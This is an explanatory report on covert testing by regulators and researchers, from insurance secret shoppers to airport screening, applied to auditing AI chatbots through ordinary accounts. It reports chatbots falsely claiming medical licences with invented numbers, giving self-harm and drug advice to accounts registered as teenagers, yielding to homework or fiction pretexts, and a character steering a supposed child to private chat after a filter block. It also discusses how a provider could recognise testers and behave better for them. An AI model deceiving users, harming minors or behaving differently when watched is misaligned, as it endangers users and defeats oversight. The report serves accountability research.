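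The callers check whether the directory is right about a doctor's network status, address and telephone number, and whether the doctor takes new patients. They also find out how soon a patient could be seen. The limit is 15 business days for routine primary care and 10 for routine outpatient mental health care, and an insurer passes if appointments are available within the limit at least 90% of the time. Insurers know the rule and the pass mark years ahead, but the receptionist who answers doesn't know that the caller is a tester.

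The surveyors must report directory errors to the state within three business days, and the state has another three to send them to the insurer for correction. States must also publish the survey results. If an insurer's patients can't get care in time, the state must send CMS a plan to fix the problem within 12 months.

CMS also required insurers on the federal marketplace to hire outside firms to run secret shopper surveys, starting with plans for 2025. This costs the government less, but it gives the survey firm a reason to please the company it is testing. The Medicaid rule avoids this conflict of interest by having the state hire the firm.

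Of the six programmes, these calls are the closest to a consistency check. The surveyors compare what an insurer has officially stated with what an ordinary caller finds, without needing access to the insurer's systems. Outsiders could test some of AI providers' published claims in a similar way, such as claims about what a product refuses to do for minors. The comparison works best when the official claim is as specific as a telephone number.

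A fixed pass mark also helps by preventing both sides from arguing afterwards about how many failures are too many. With a 90% standard, however, the sample has to be reasonably large, because an insurer whose true pass rate is exactly 90% would still score below 90% in about a third of 20-call samples.

### Invented applicants for health insurance

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses fictitious applicants to test whether the federal health insurance marketplace can tell them from real ones. People buy private insurance through the marketplace, which is run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), and many receive a subsidy that the government pays directly to the insurer.

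GAO's latest review, *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), was requested by three House committee chairmen. GAO created 20 fictitious identities and acted as an ordinary consumer would, including following the website's instructions to make phone calls. CMS could have guessed from GAO's earlier published tests that more might follow, but it could not have guessed which applicants would be fictitious.

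Four of the invented people applied in October 2024 for coverage for the rest of that year, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. All four got subsidised insurance, at a cost of about $2,350 a month. Two applied through the HealthCare.gov website. As GAO expected, they failed the online identity check, which uses questions drawn from credit reports that invented people don't have. The marketplace then cleared both on the basis of fictitious documents. The other two applied through insurance brokers, and nobody asked them for proof of identity. The brokers' software flagged their Social Security numbers as unverified, but each broker rang the marketplace's call centre and got the application through.

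The later checks on eligibility also failed. GAO mostly ignored requests for supporting documents, and because it had applied late in the year, the deadlines for sending them fell after the insurance had ended. In one case the marketplace wrote that it had verified the applicant's income from the documents submitted, although GAO had submitted none.

GAO sought 2025 insurance for all 20 identities, including the original four. The marketplace initially approved subsidised policies for 19, and GAO dropped the remaining application when the broker stopped replying. The marketplace later cancelled one policy because the applicant hadn't supplied proof of citizenship. In September 2025 the other 18 were still active and together cost the government more than $10,000 a month. GAO left the details of how the 2025 applicants got through for a later report. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026),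 published in July, still described that investigation as ongoing.

Eighteen of GAO's 20 attempts succeeded, which shows that an invented person can get through by more than one route. A single success would have shown nearly as much. GAO warns that its results illustrate possible weaknesses and can't be generalised to everyone who enrols, so they don't mean that 90% of fraudulent applications succeed, let alone that most customers are fraudulent.

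To gauge the scale, GAO used records that only CMS and other agencies could supply. It found more than 29,000 Social Security numbers that had each been used for over a year's worth of subsidised insurance within 2023. One was used for more than 125 policies and over 71 years of insurance. Some of this could be due to typing errors, and GAO was still examining the cases. It is still sensible to combine covert applications with records, because the applications show that a control can fail and the records indicate how often it might be failing. An auditor could similarly use covert accounts to show that a child can get past a chatbot's age check, but would need the provider's data to estimate how many children do.

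GAO can't fine anyone, but it reports to Congress and makes recommendations. As of December 2025 it had made none from the covert tests because the work was unfinished. In the July report, on insurance brokers, GAO recommended that CMS use stronger checks, such as a one-time passcode, to confirm that customers have agreed to what a broker does in their name. The health department accepted the recommendation. GAO describes its latest covert test results as generally consistent with those for 2014 to 2016, so publishing the earlier results evidently wasn't enough to fix the problems they revealed.

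This programme uses the most elaborate deception of the six, including counterfeit documents. A public body runs it to test another part of the same government, and follows professional standards for both audits and investigations. A private researcher who copied the method would be in a very different legal position.

### Temu

The European Commission's case against Temu, an online marketplace, is the most recent of the six. It is also the closest to AI in one respect, because the company under test is a large digital platform that controls what each customer sees. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms in the European Union to assess the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal products, and take steps to reduce them.

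The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Temu in October 2024, after first requesting information in June. At that time or earlier, an independent testing organisation bought products from the site for the Commission and had them examined. In July 2025, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2025) used the results to conclude that shoppers were very likely to find non-compliant baby toys and small electronics on the site.

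In its final decision on 28 May 2026, the European Commission fined Temu €200 million. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity, because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could choke a child. The announcement gives no sample sizes or exact failure rates, and the word "selected" suggests that the testers didn't choose products at random.

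The Commission fined Temu for a poor risk assessment, not for the chargers themselves. The assessment had relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers would meet illegal goods. The covert purchases gave the Commission evidence to compare with Temu's own account. They only had to show that the assessment had missed a problem a moderately careful shopper could find, not what share of the whole catalogue was illegal.

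Besides the purchases, the Commission used Temu's risk assessment reports, its replies to two formal requests for information, material from third parties, and data from customs and market surveillance authorities. Those data showed high rates of non-compliance in the same product categories, so a company dismissing the purchases as a biased sample would have had to explain the official data too.

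Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit a plan to correct its risk assessment. A board of national regulators then had a month to give an opinion on the plan, and the Commission had another month to decide, which would take the process to about the end of October. Temu could face periodic penalty payments if it doesn't comply.

Nineteen months passed between the opening of proceedings and the fine. That delay is tolerable for chargers, which stay as dangerous as when they were bought and can be retested in the laboratory if the seller disputes the result. A chatbot may change several times in 19 months, and no one can rerun the old version unless the provider has kept it. A similar case against an AI provider would therefore depend heavily on how well the testers recorded their conversations.

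### The six designs compared

| Programme | Legal basis | Who plays the customer | What the firm under test knows | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice, UK | Handbook guidance on how the FCA gathers information | FCA representatives or market research staff | Sometimes the issue in advance, never the shopper | Feedback, closer supervision or enforcement |
| Tobacco sales, US | Tobacco Control Act | Under-age buyers supervised by trained inspectors | Nothing in advance; a posted notice soon after a reported sale | Warning letter, rising fines, ban on tobacco sales |
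| Housing, US | Fair Housing Act; *Havens* for private testers | Pairs of testers matched in all but one trait | Nothing about individual tests | Lawsuits; the national study only measures |
| Medicaid insurers, US | CMS rule of 2024 | Callers from an independent survey firm | The standard and the yearly survey, but not which calls | Corrected directories, published results, plan to improve access |
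| Federal insurance marketplace, US | Request from Congress, under GAO's audit and investigation standards | GAO investigators using invented identities | That GAO tests from time to time, but not which applicants | Public report and recommendations |
| Temu, EU | Digital Services Act | Independent testing organisation | That an investigation is open, but not which orders | Fine, compulsory action plan, possible periodic penalties |

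Unlike nearly all of these firms, an AI provider can keep a searchable record of every conversation, linked to an account. A tobacconist notified of a test can't easily identify the next under-age buyer, but a provider that learns the wording and date of a test could find the account, look for others that behave like it, and recognise them next time. Prompt, detailed notice therefore transfers worst to AI products, and an authority might have to delay it, withhold the exact questions or retire the accounts after each round. Announcing the subject but not the tester transfers well, as do a published pass mark and an outside testing firm that the provider doesn't pay. Matched pairs transfer too, although identical questions could reveal the testers. The provider's records can also help the regulator, because an authority with the power to demand them can compare the provider's copy of a disputed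 conversation with the tester's, which is better evidence than a bank adviser's memory of a meeting.

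## How often are covert testers recognised, and does covert testing change what firms do?

Covert testing depends on the firm believing the tester is an ordinary customer. The best evidence on how often testers go undetected comes from medicine, where researchers send trained actors, called standardised patients, to clinics with invented complaints and later ask the doctors whether they suspected anyone.

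### How often doctors spot the actors

Most studies report that covert testers are rarely recognised. *Using unannounced standardised patients to obtain data on quality of care* (Wiseman, Lagarde and colleagues, 2019) discusses studies in poorer countries in which actors visited doctors as patients. In the more careful studies, researchers contact the doctors after the visits and ask for details of any patient they suspected was fake, such as age, sex and symptoms, to check whether they suspected the right person. Doctors usually identify 5% of the actors or fewer.

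*Can patients improve the quality of care they receive* describes a trial in Senegal in which actors posing as patients visited health workers. Researchers telephoned the health workers about eight weeks after the visits and found that 8.6% of consultations had aroused suspicion. Most of the health workers had known that an actor would come within six to eight months, but not which illness the actor would pretend to have.

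Rates also depend on what counts as detection. In 2003 and 2004, actors made 298 visits to 152 American primary care doctors and described symptoms of depression or a stress-related disorder. The doctors unambiguously detected the actor in 5% of visits, but had at least some suspicion in 23.6%.

Kahan, Liu and colleagues (2004) found a much higher rate in *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients*. Trainee family doctors recognised actors posing as problem drinkers with high blood pressure or insomnia on 45 of 104 visits (43%). They usually did so because the actor didn't behave like a drinker or came from a different social class than the clinic's typical patients. The trainees also had experience with actors, because medical schools use them in teaching and exams.

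Published detection rates may be too low. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients (USPs)* (2025) covered 128 articles and found no information on detection for 48 of the studies. Some of the reported rates are also weak evidence. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study of online consultations in China in 2022, gives a detection rate of zero because no doctor voiced suspicion, so a doctor who had doubts but kept quiet would count as not having detected the tester. This limitation matters because online consultations are the closest of these settings to a conversation with a chatbot.

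All these rates depend on a busy person noticing something odd during one visit and, in many studies, remembering it weeks later. An AI provider can search its records of every account, so the low rates for doctors are weak evidence of how often the provider would recognise a covert tester's account.

### When recognition changes the result

Recognition distorts a test only if the doctor then treats the actor differently. The distortion equals the share of visits recognised multiplied by the improvement in treatment on those visits. If doctors recognise 5% of actors and score 20 points higher on those visits, the average rises by one point, which hardly matters. At the 43% recognition rate that Kahan and colleagues found, it would rise by almost nine points.

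Kahan and colleagues found that the trainees scored substantially higher for treatment on visits where they had spotted the actor, even when the researchers compared two visits to the same trainee. The trainees evidently knew more about helping problem drinkers than they usually put into practice.

Suspicion made less difference in the American depression visits. Doctors who strongly suspected an actor were more likely to refer the patient to a mental health specialist, but the study found no such difference in antidepressant prescriptions or follow-up advice. Recognition can therefore distort only some of the measures taken from a visit.

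Some researchers exclude visits that staff recognised. For *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, pharmacists agreed to telephone the researchers with the date, time and drug whenever they suspected a covert visit. In *Using the Simulated Patient Methodology to Assess Paracetamol-Related Counselling for Headache*, pharmacists filled in a form instead. This method works only if staff report their suspicions honestly. An auditor of AI products couldn't rely on it, because a provider giving covert accounts special treatment would have a strong reason to hide its suspicions.

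Even an unrecognised tester may be treated differently from a regular customer. Shopkeepers may be stricter with strangers than with teenagers they know, and *Assessing the Effectiveness of Tobacco 21 Laws to Reduce Underage Access* argues that single, often supervised, purchase attempts don't reflect how people really buy tobacco. *Retailer Compliance With Tobacco 21 in New Jersey, 2019-2020* used a "familiarity protocol", in which buyers first become familiar to the shop, and under-age buyers succeeded more than 40% of the time. A new account is similarly unfamiliar to the firm that runs the chatbot.

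### Tip-offs at American airports

Staff can find out about a tester from a warning, without recognising the tester themselves. The best-documented warnings come from American airports, where government investigators try to get forbidden items or false documents past the staff who screen passengers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for this screening.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) found that, between August 2003 and May 2004, staff in the airport's screening control room followed covert testers by surveillance camera and on foot, and tipped off checkpoints about where the testers were and what they looked like.

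TSA managers said they had wanted the control room to track testers so that it could respond quickly to security breaches. They denied ordering anyone to send out descriptions, but staff of the screening contractor, Covenant Aviation Security, gave the inspector general evidence that a TSA manager had done so. The descriptions stopped when a control room employee refused to provide them and urged Covenant's management to intervene, but the control room kept telling supervisors when a test was starting until January 2005. The investigations began after a screener complained by letter in November 2004.

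In April 2006, a TSA office emailed about 388 employees a warning about undercover tests under way at airports. The email described two testers and their methods, which included changing the date on a boarding pass. A senior official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had already read it. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), four recipients worked at airports that were still due for testing. Nobody at the TSA told the inspector general about the email. The inspector general's team had 11 more airports to visit and could have changed its testers or methods if it had known.

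The TSA replied that airport police had spread the warning first, and that the duty officer who passed it on had not meant to tip anyone off. The inspector general didn't accept this, reasoning that if TSA staff had really believed impostors were probing airport security, they would have alerted the FBI or the agency's own intelligence section, and they had done neither. Neither inquiry estimated how much the warnings had improved the screeners' results.

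The choice of testers alone can sometimes reveal a test. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Not to Red Team* describes airport tests in which screeners could identify the testers by their appearance or knew them personally. The TSA responded that it would give local security directors more authority to use testers from outside the government.

The San Francisco airport case is the closest of these to what an AI provider could do. People in a central office could watch the whole airport and tell checkpoint staff whom to look out for, so the staff didn't need to spot testers themselves. A provider has a similar view of all its accounts. The airport scheme needed many people to cooperate every time, and it ended because one of them refused. A provider could automate the warnings with a few engineers, although the code and logs would be evidence for an investigator with the power to demand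 them.

### Do covert checks change behaviour?

Covert checks can change behaviour in two ways. The authority can find a violation and correct or punish it, or firms can behave better because any customer might be a tester. Only the second effect, deterrence, protects customers of untested firms.

Some of the strongest evidence of improvement comes from Stockholm County. Feltmann, Gripenberg and Elgán sent young-looking 18-year-olds without identification to buy cigarettes at 257 outlets in 2017 and again in 2019 (*Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers*, 2022). Between the two rounds, officials in some municipalities told retailers that checks were coming, carried out their own test purchases and discussed the results with the clerk, manager and owner. The refusal rate rose from 70.4% to 95.8% in those municipalities and from about 81% to 85.2%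 elsewhere.

The study was not randomised, and the checked municipalities started lower, so they had more room to improve. The researchers also moved two municipalities between the groups after learning which had actually carried out the checks. Still, the difference is large, even though Swedish officials couldn't use the results to impose sanctions. Most of the checked municipalities had done their checks in 2018, so the improvement seems to have lasted at least several months.

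Police checks on alcohol sales in the United States had a smaller and shorter effect. Immediately after a check, the likelihood of an illegal sale at that establishment fell by 17%. Within three months the reduction had shrunk to 8.2% in bars and restaurants and had disappeared in shops. *Preventing youth access to alcohol* (2005), which reports the trial, concludes that police need to repeat the checks regularly to maintain deterrence. *Complying with the minimum drinking age*, a summary of the same trial, reports that the effect spread little to other outlets in the community.

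The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Preventing Smoking in Young People*, a review of measures to keep tobacco from teenagers, describes an Australian programme in which the share of shops breaking the law fell from 30.8% in 1994 to 8.1% in 1996. The fall followed both well-publicised prosecutions and a campaign to teach retailers about the law, so the figures don't show the effect of the prosecutions alone. In several earlier studies summarised by Feltmann and colleagues, illegal sales fell just as much in places without the new measures, which is why a comparison group is needed.

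Fewer illegal sales may also do little to reduce the harm that sales bans are meant to prevent. Feltmann and colleagues cite a Swiss analysis which found that sales bans had only a marginal effect on teenage smoking, because teenagers bought cigarettes through their peers. Similarly, a user refused by one chatbot can try another. Alcohol checks may have done more to reduce harm. Newswise's *Statewide retail alcohol compliance checks cut drink-driving crashes*, a press release about almost 65,000 checks in one state, links them to fewer crashes among drivers under 21. The researchers used older drivers as a comparison, but other changes affecting young drivers could still explain part of the difference.

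Airport screening is the clearest case of heavy covert testing without a lasting solution. Schneier (2007), in *New TSA Report*, quotes a newspaper account of screeners in San Francisco who faced several tests a day and found about 80% of the fake bombs. A classified TSA report credited constant testing with making screeners more alert, and the TSA began daily covert tests at every checkpoint in the country. (San Francisco was also the airport where the control room had earlier tipped off the checkpoints, although nothing shows that this explains the 80%.)

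Eight years later, screeners failed 67 of 70 tests by government teams, according to ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*. Security Sales' *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* reports that when ABC asked a source whether the failure rate in a later round was 80%, the source said that was "in the ballpark". Years of testing had clearly not fixed the problem. But these teams set out to beat the system, so their results aren't comparable with those of routine tests and don't prove that the daily testing was useless.

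This may be partly because finding a weakness doesn't oblige anyone to fix it. GAO's *Aviation Security*, the public version of a 2019 audit, concluded that the TSA still needed to address vulnerabilities that its own covert tests had found. In 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that after five months the TSA had not responded to the inspector general's latest covert test findings.

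### How large does the penalty have to be?

A firm that cares only about money is deterred from breaking a rule only when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose that breaking the rule gains the firm G, and that the authority finds the violation with probability q and then imposes a penalty P. The expected penalty is q × P, so P must exceed G/q to deter the firm.

The FDA inspects each American tobacco shop just under three times in ten years on average, so the chance of a visit in any year is roughly 0.28. If a shop makes $400 a year from illegal tobacco sales and every inspection exposes the violation, the penalty would have to exceed $400/0.28, or about $1,430, to make those sales unprofitable. If the clerk sells to only half of the under-age buyers, an inspection will miss the problem half the time, and the figure doubles to about $2,860. The FDA's fine for a second violation within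 a year is at most $365, so on these assumptions the early fines are far too small to deter a shopkeeper who thinks only about profit.

Most shops nevertheless refuse most under-age buyers, and retailers in Stockholm improved without facing any fine. Many retailers presumably either want to obey the law and need only a reminder, or worry about their reputation. Those who weigh the risk have to estimate how likely a check is, and the alcohol results suggest that a recent visit raises their estimate for a few months.

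A large AI provider can make this calculation more carefully, and it can also lower q by recognising testers. Suppose it saves $1 million by leaving out a safeguard for teenagers, and covert tests have a 20% chance of revealing this. A penalty above $5 million would deter it. If the provider learns to recognise most testers and switches the safeguard on for them, the chance might fall to 2%, and the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. An authority could respond by making special treatment of testers a separate offence with a heavy penalty. The provider would also face some uncertainty, because it can count only the testers it recognises.

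In other ways, AI products are easier to police than shops. There are few large providers, so an authority could test all of them regularly instead of relying on checks at one firm to deter the others. Correcting a filter also has a more lasting effect than instructing a shop assistant, who might forget after three months. But a new version of the product could undo the correction at once, so an authority should repeat its tests after major updates as well as on a regular schedule.

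## What have covert accounts already found in AI products?

People who test chatbots through ordinary accounts have found them claiming medical licences they don't hold and giving dangerous advice to users registered as 13-year-olds. Most of the testers worked for campaign groups or newsrooms, but one was a state investigator in Pennsylvania, and his conversation with a chatbot led to a lawsuit.

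### The chatbot psychiatrist in Pennsylvania

Character.AI is a role-playing service where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a department investigator opened a free account on the website from Harrisburg. He searched for "psychiatry", found a large number of characters, and chose one called Emilie. Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

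The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if Emilie could do the assessment, to see whether medication might help, and it replied that it technically could because this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to be licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number.

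On 1 May 2026 the State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court (case 220 MD 2026). The state's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone except a doctor to practise medicine or claim authority to practise it, for instance by using the title "physician". The board doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, and the court must order a stop to any unlawful practice it finds. One conversation could therefore be enough for an order if the court holds the company responsible for the chatbot Emilie's answers.

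The false licence is also unusually easy to prove, because the department only had to check whether the number was valid. An under-age tobacco purchase is similarly easy to prove, while most questions about chatbot safety are harder to settle.

The investigator used an ordinary account but signed up with his government email address, so Character.AI could have identified him by searching its users for official addresses. This hardly weakens the result, because a company that recognised a state investigator would want its chatbot to behave better than usual. If Emilie had refused to discuss his symptoms, the email address would have been a serious problem, because nobody could have ruled out special treatment.

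The published evidence is thin in other ways. The petition quotes fragments of the conversation, doesn't date it and attaches no transcript. It reports about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie by 17 April 2026, but it doesn't define an interaction, and the figure doesn't measure how many users asked about a licence or believed the answer. Pennsylvania's press release, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Over Fake Medical Claim*, reports that other characters also claimed to be licensed professionals, but it mentions only one invalid licence number. However, the investigator verified the petition's facts under penalty of law, so the court has a named witness.

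The test came out of a wider effort. White reports in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* that 12 department employees had been looking since February for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. The department also set up a hotline and complaint form, which had brought in 18 complaints by May. It would not say who made the complaint about Character.AI.

The Indian Express' *Character.AI chatbots urged users to self-harm, Kentucky lawsuit alleges* describes a filing with far more alarming quotations than Pennsylvania's petition, including one in which a Character.AI chatbot advised a user to starve for a week or two. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children, but it is unclear how the conversations came about or how far the users steered them. Pennsylvania's evidence is easier to assess because the petition sets out what the investigator did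 to get it.

### The company's defence and the state of the case

Character.AI declined to comment on Pennsylvania's lawsuit, but a spokesperson told Engadget (*Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*) that the characters are user-made fiction for entertainment and role-play. The spokesperson said every chat carries prominent disclaimers telling users to treat what a character says as fiction and not to rely on it for professional advice. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues in part that a user who knows a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

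That argument would be stronger in a lawsuit by an injured patient. The Pennsylvania board objects to the claim to be a doctor, and the provisions it cites don't require anyone to have relied on that claim. Another law firm's analysis, Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), notes that merely using a protected title may be enough for a violation under many state laws. The petition doesn't mention the disclaimers, so the court will presumably have to decide how much they matter.

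The other difficulty is that a user wrote the character. The lawyer Elena Gurevich, quoted in the trade publication PPC Land, thinks the question is whether the company designed its product in a way that foreseeably allowed this. The search results may help the state, because the company will find it harder to present Emilie as an accident if one search for "psychiatry" brings up many such characters.

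The case was still pending in August, according to *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026), and Holland & Knight's article of 9 November mentions no ruling. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service was still running and would close if no buyer offered to continue it. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against an American company, but not those brought by governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so Pennsylvania may be able to continue its case.

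If the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the test, but the stored conversations may survive. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the lead bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes the app, the user accounts and the chats. Those chats presumably include the investigator's conversation with Emilie.

### The same questions on other services

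In June 2026 the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the state's test on other products. A reporter listed ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, then picked an existing doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one. The reporter described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked.

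Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini didn't claim to be licensed, which suggests that a provider can prevent the false claim. But the test was small, and the article doesn't report how many times the reporter tried each product. A chatbot that declines once may comply on another attempt. The article also doesn't describe what happened on the other five role-playing services on the list.

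The five failures also differ in seriousness. On Talkie, the reporter found a character called Dr. Jenna with more than 1,300 followers. It suggested that the symptoms could come from depression, claimed five years of practice and gave its licence number as 12345. Anyone looking for a doctor on Talkie could have found the same character. The Replika chatbot first declined to give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who gives that instruction knows the doctor is invented, so the Replika result is much weaker evidence that the product misleads people.

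Kindroid didn't dispute what its chatbot had done. The company said that a model playing a doctor will make up a licence number just as it would make up a patient's history, and that it can't consult the state's register. Replika said it had never offered itself as a medical service and had "taken measures" in response to valid concerns raised by the lawsuit. The other three companies didn't answer the questions about their safeguards.

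These explanations are plausible, but they don't show whether users are misled. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that she wasn't convinced people take in the disclaimers. A covert tester can't settle this, because the tester already knows the doctor isn't real.

Short tests like these can also miss problems that develop slowly. The Consumer Federation of America describes a test of chatbot characters in which the safeguards weakened as conversations went on. Two characters eventually supported the user in tapering off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision and wrote personalised plans for it. One encouraged the user to follow its advice instead of the doctor's.

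### Adults posing as children

In most of the other published tests, adult researchers pose as minors by registering an account with a child's age and writing as a child might. This was easy on ChatGPT in 2025, when new users only had to enter a birthdate that made them at least 13, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

Researchers from the campaign group ParentsTogether Action (2025), working with the Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI chatbots through accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and some of the harmful behaviour began within minutes. The total depends on what the researchers chose to talk about and what they counted as harmful, so it doesn't show how often a typical child would encounter harm. But even if only a third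 of those interactions were harmful, that would be more than four an hour.

That year Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chats. The company was already facing lawsuits over harm to young users, so the ban is poor evidence of the researchers' impact.

Brinsa describes a similar test that has since appeared in the company's bankruptcy case. A character that claimed to be 21 was in a sexual exchange with a researcher posing as a 12-year-old when Character.AI's filter blocked a message. The character then tried to move the supposed child to a private chat. The filter had blocked one message without ending the conversation, and a test of single questions would have missed this weakness.

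The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and advocacy group, tested ChatGPT for a report called *Fake Friend* (2025). Its summary, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, describes accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: Bridget, who had suicidal thoughts; Sophie, who was fixated on losing weight; and Brad, who was interested in alcohol and drugs. Testers used each account to talk to ChatGPT for up to two hours and included 20 prepared prompts on that teenager's subject.

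CCDH's headline figure, that 53% of 1,200 responses were harmful, comes from OpenAI's developer API, not from those accounts. The group sent each of the 60 prompts through the API 20 times to test on a larger scale. The 53% therefore can't be applied to the app, which produced harmful content less often than the API in the McGill tests. The evidence about what the app told a supposed child comes from three accounts.

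This distinction may soon matter in court. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents, and CCDH claims that *Fake Friend* is helping the state's case (Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, 2026). If Oregon relied on the 53%, OpenAI could reply that no child had received those answers.

### CCDH's second test

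CCDH, which now calls itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested ChatGPT again in October 2026, this time using only ordinary accounts. According to Brinsa, the researchers set up four accounts for 13-year-olds on the free version, in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. After waiting at least a day, they asked the same 30 questions from each account, each in a new conversation. The questions were split equally among eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

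The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. Some of these gave crisis contacts alongside the dangerous information. Another assessor might have judged a few of them differently, but a helpline number doesn't make instructions for self-harm safe.

The researchers spent up to 20 more minutes trying to get harmful answers to the 71 questions whose first answers they had judged safe, often by presenting the question as homework, research or fiction. This brought the total number of harmful answers to 98 out of 120, or 82%. Newsroom America attributes the increase to "simple bypass techniques", but the extra attempts may also have contributed. If every attempt had a 41% chance of producing a harmful answer, whatever the wording, asking the 71 questions once more would produce about 29 more harmful answers and raise the total to 65%. Repetition alone would probably add fewer,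 because some questions are more likely than others to produce harmful answers. Repeating the questions without the pretexts, as a comparison, would have shown how much the pretexts added.

Partway through the follow-up round, one of ChatGPT's safeguards led OpenAI to warn the parent and then pause the Irish teenager's account. The researchers counted the unfinished attempts as safe, so the 82% figure is, if anything, too low. A real child asking the same questions should also have triggered the pause, so it doesn't mean OpenAI had recognised a tester.

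OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the findings and argued that CCDH's method isn't applied consistently across AI products. That would be a good objection to ranking ChatGPT below its competitors on this evidence, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT gave harmful answers to accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

### Warnings to parents

OpenAI promises to notify parents when a teenager whose account is linked to theirs appears to be in crisis. Its system looks for signs that the teenager might come to harm, and trained reviewers then decide whether to contact the parent. In CCDH's test, the British and Irish parents each received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, and the Irish parent later received another. The American and Canadian parents received nothing during testing or for at least five days afterwards.

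Newsroom America reports that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases", while Brinsa writes that two of the four parents got a warning. Both descriptions fit the same data. Three alerts in 120 tests is very few, but a parent may need only one alert to act, and by that standard the system worked for half the families. A tester should decide before starting whether to measure success by the share of tests that trigger an alert or the share of families that receive one.

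Four accounts are too few to show that the alerts work in Europe but not in North America. If two of the four had received alerts at random, there would still have been a one in three chance that both were on the same side of the Atlantic.

A larger test, by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, found similar gaps. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the overall alert count in its title.

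TechRadar's *'Unacceptable risk'* explains that the researchers used accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds and consulted medical experts, including child psychiatrists and a paediatrician, to evaluate the responses. ChatGPT didn't direct the teenager to appropriate help in more than a quarter of the situations that experts had designed to require it. The group's criticisms are more credible because it also reported what worked, including ChatGPT's refusal to take part in explicit sexual role-play.

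In a statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), OpenAI suggested that most of the testing may have started and finished before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the results wouldn't show whether the notifications work as designed. The objection is serious, and only OpenAI has the records to prove it. But CCDH waited at least a day after linking its accounts, and two of its four parents still received nothing. Parents would also want to know about a delay, since a family that links its accounts in an emergency will probably assume that protection starts at once.

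The testers did eventually trigger alerts on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Perhaps the system needs a history to distinguish a teenager in distress from one doing homework, or perhaps the controls on the new accounts weren't yet active, as OpenAI suggests. Either way, testers using only new accounts would have concluded that the alerts never worked, though they might have missed the failure if they had used only old ones. Because new accounts are the quickest to create, covert tests will tend to measure how a product treats its newest users.

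### No comparison with an official audit

The tests of parental alerts compared OpenAI's public promises with what happened on ordinary accounts, much as secret shoppers check insurers' directories, and they needed no cooperation from the company. None of the tests described here compared covert results with what the provider had shown an official auditor. CCDH came closest in 2025, when it used both the app and the API, but any developer can use the API, and CCDH used it only to test at scale.

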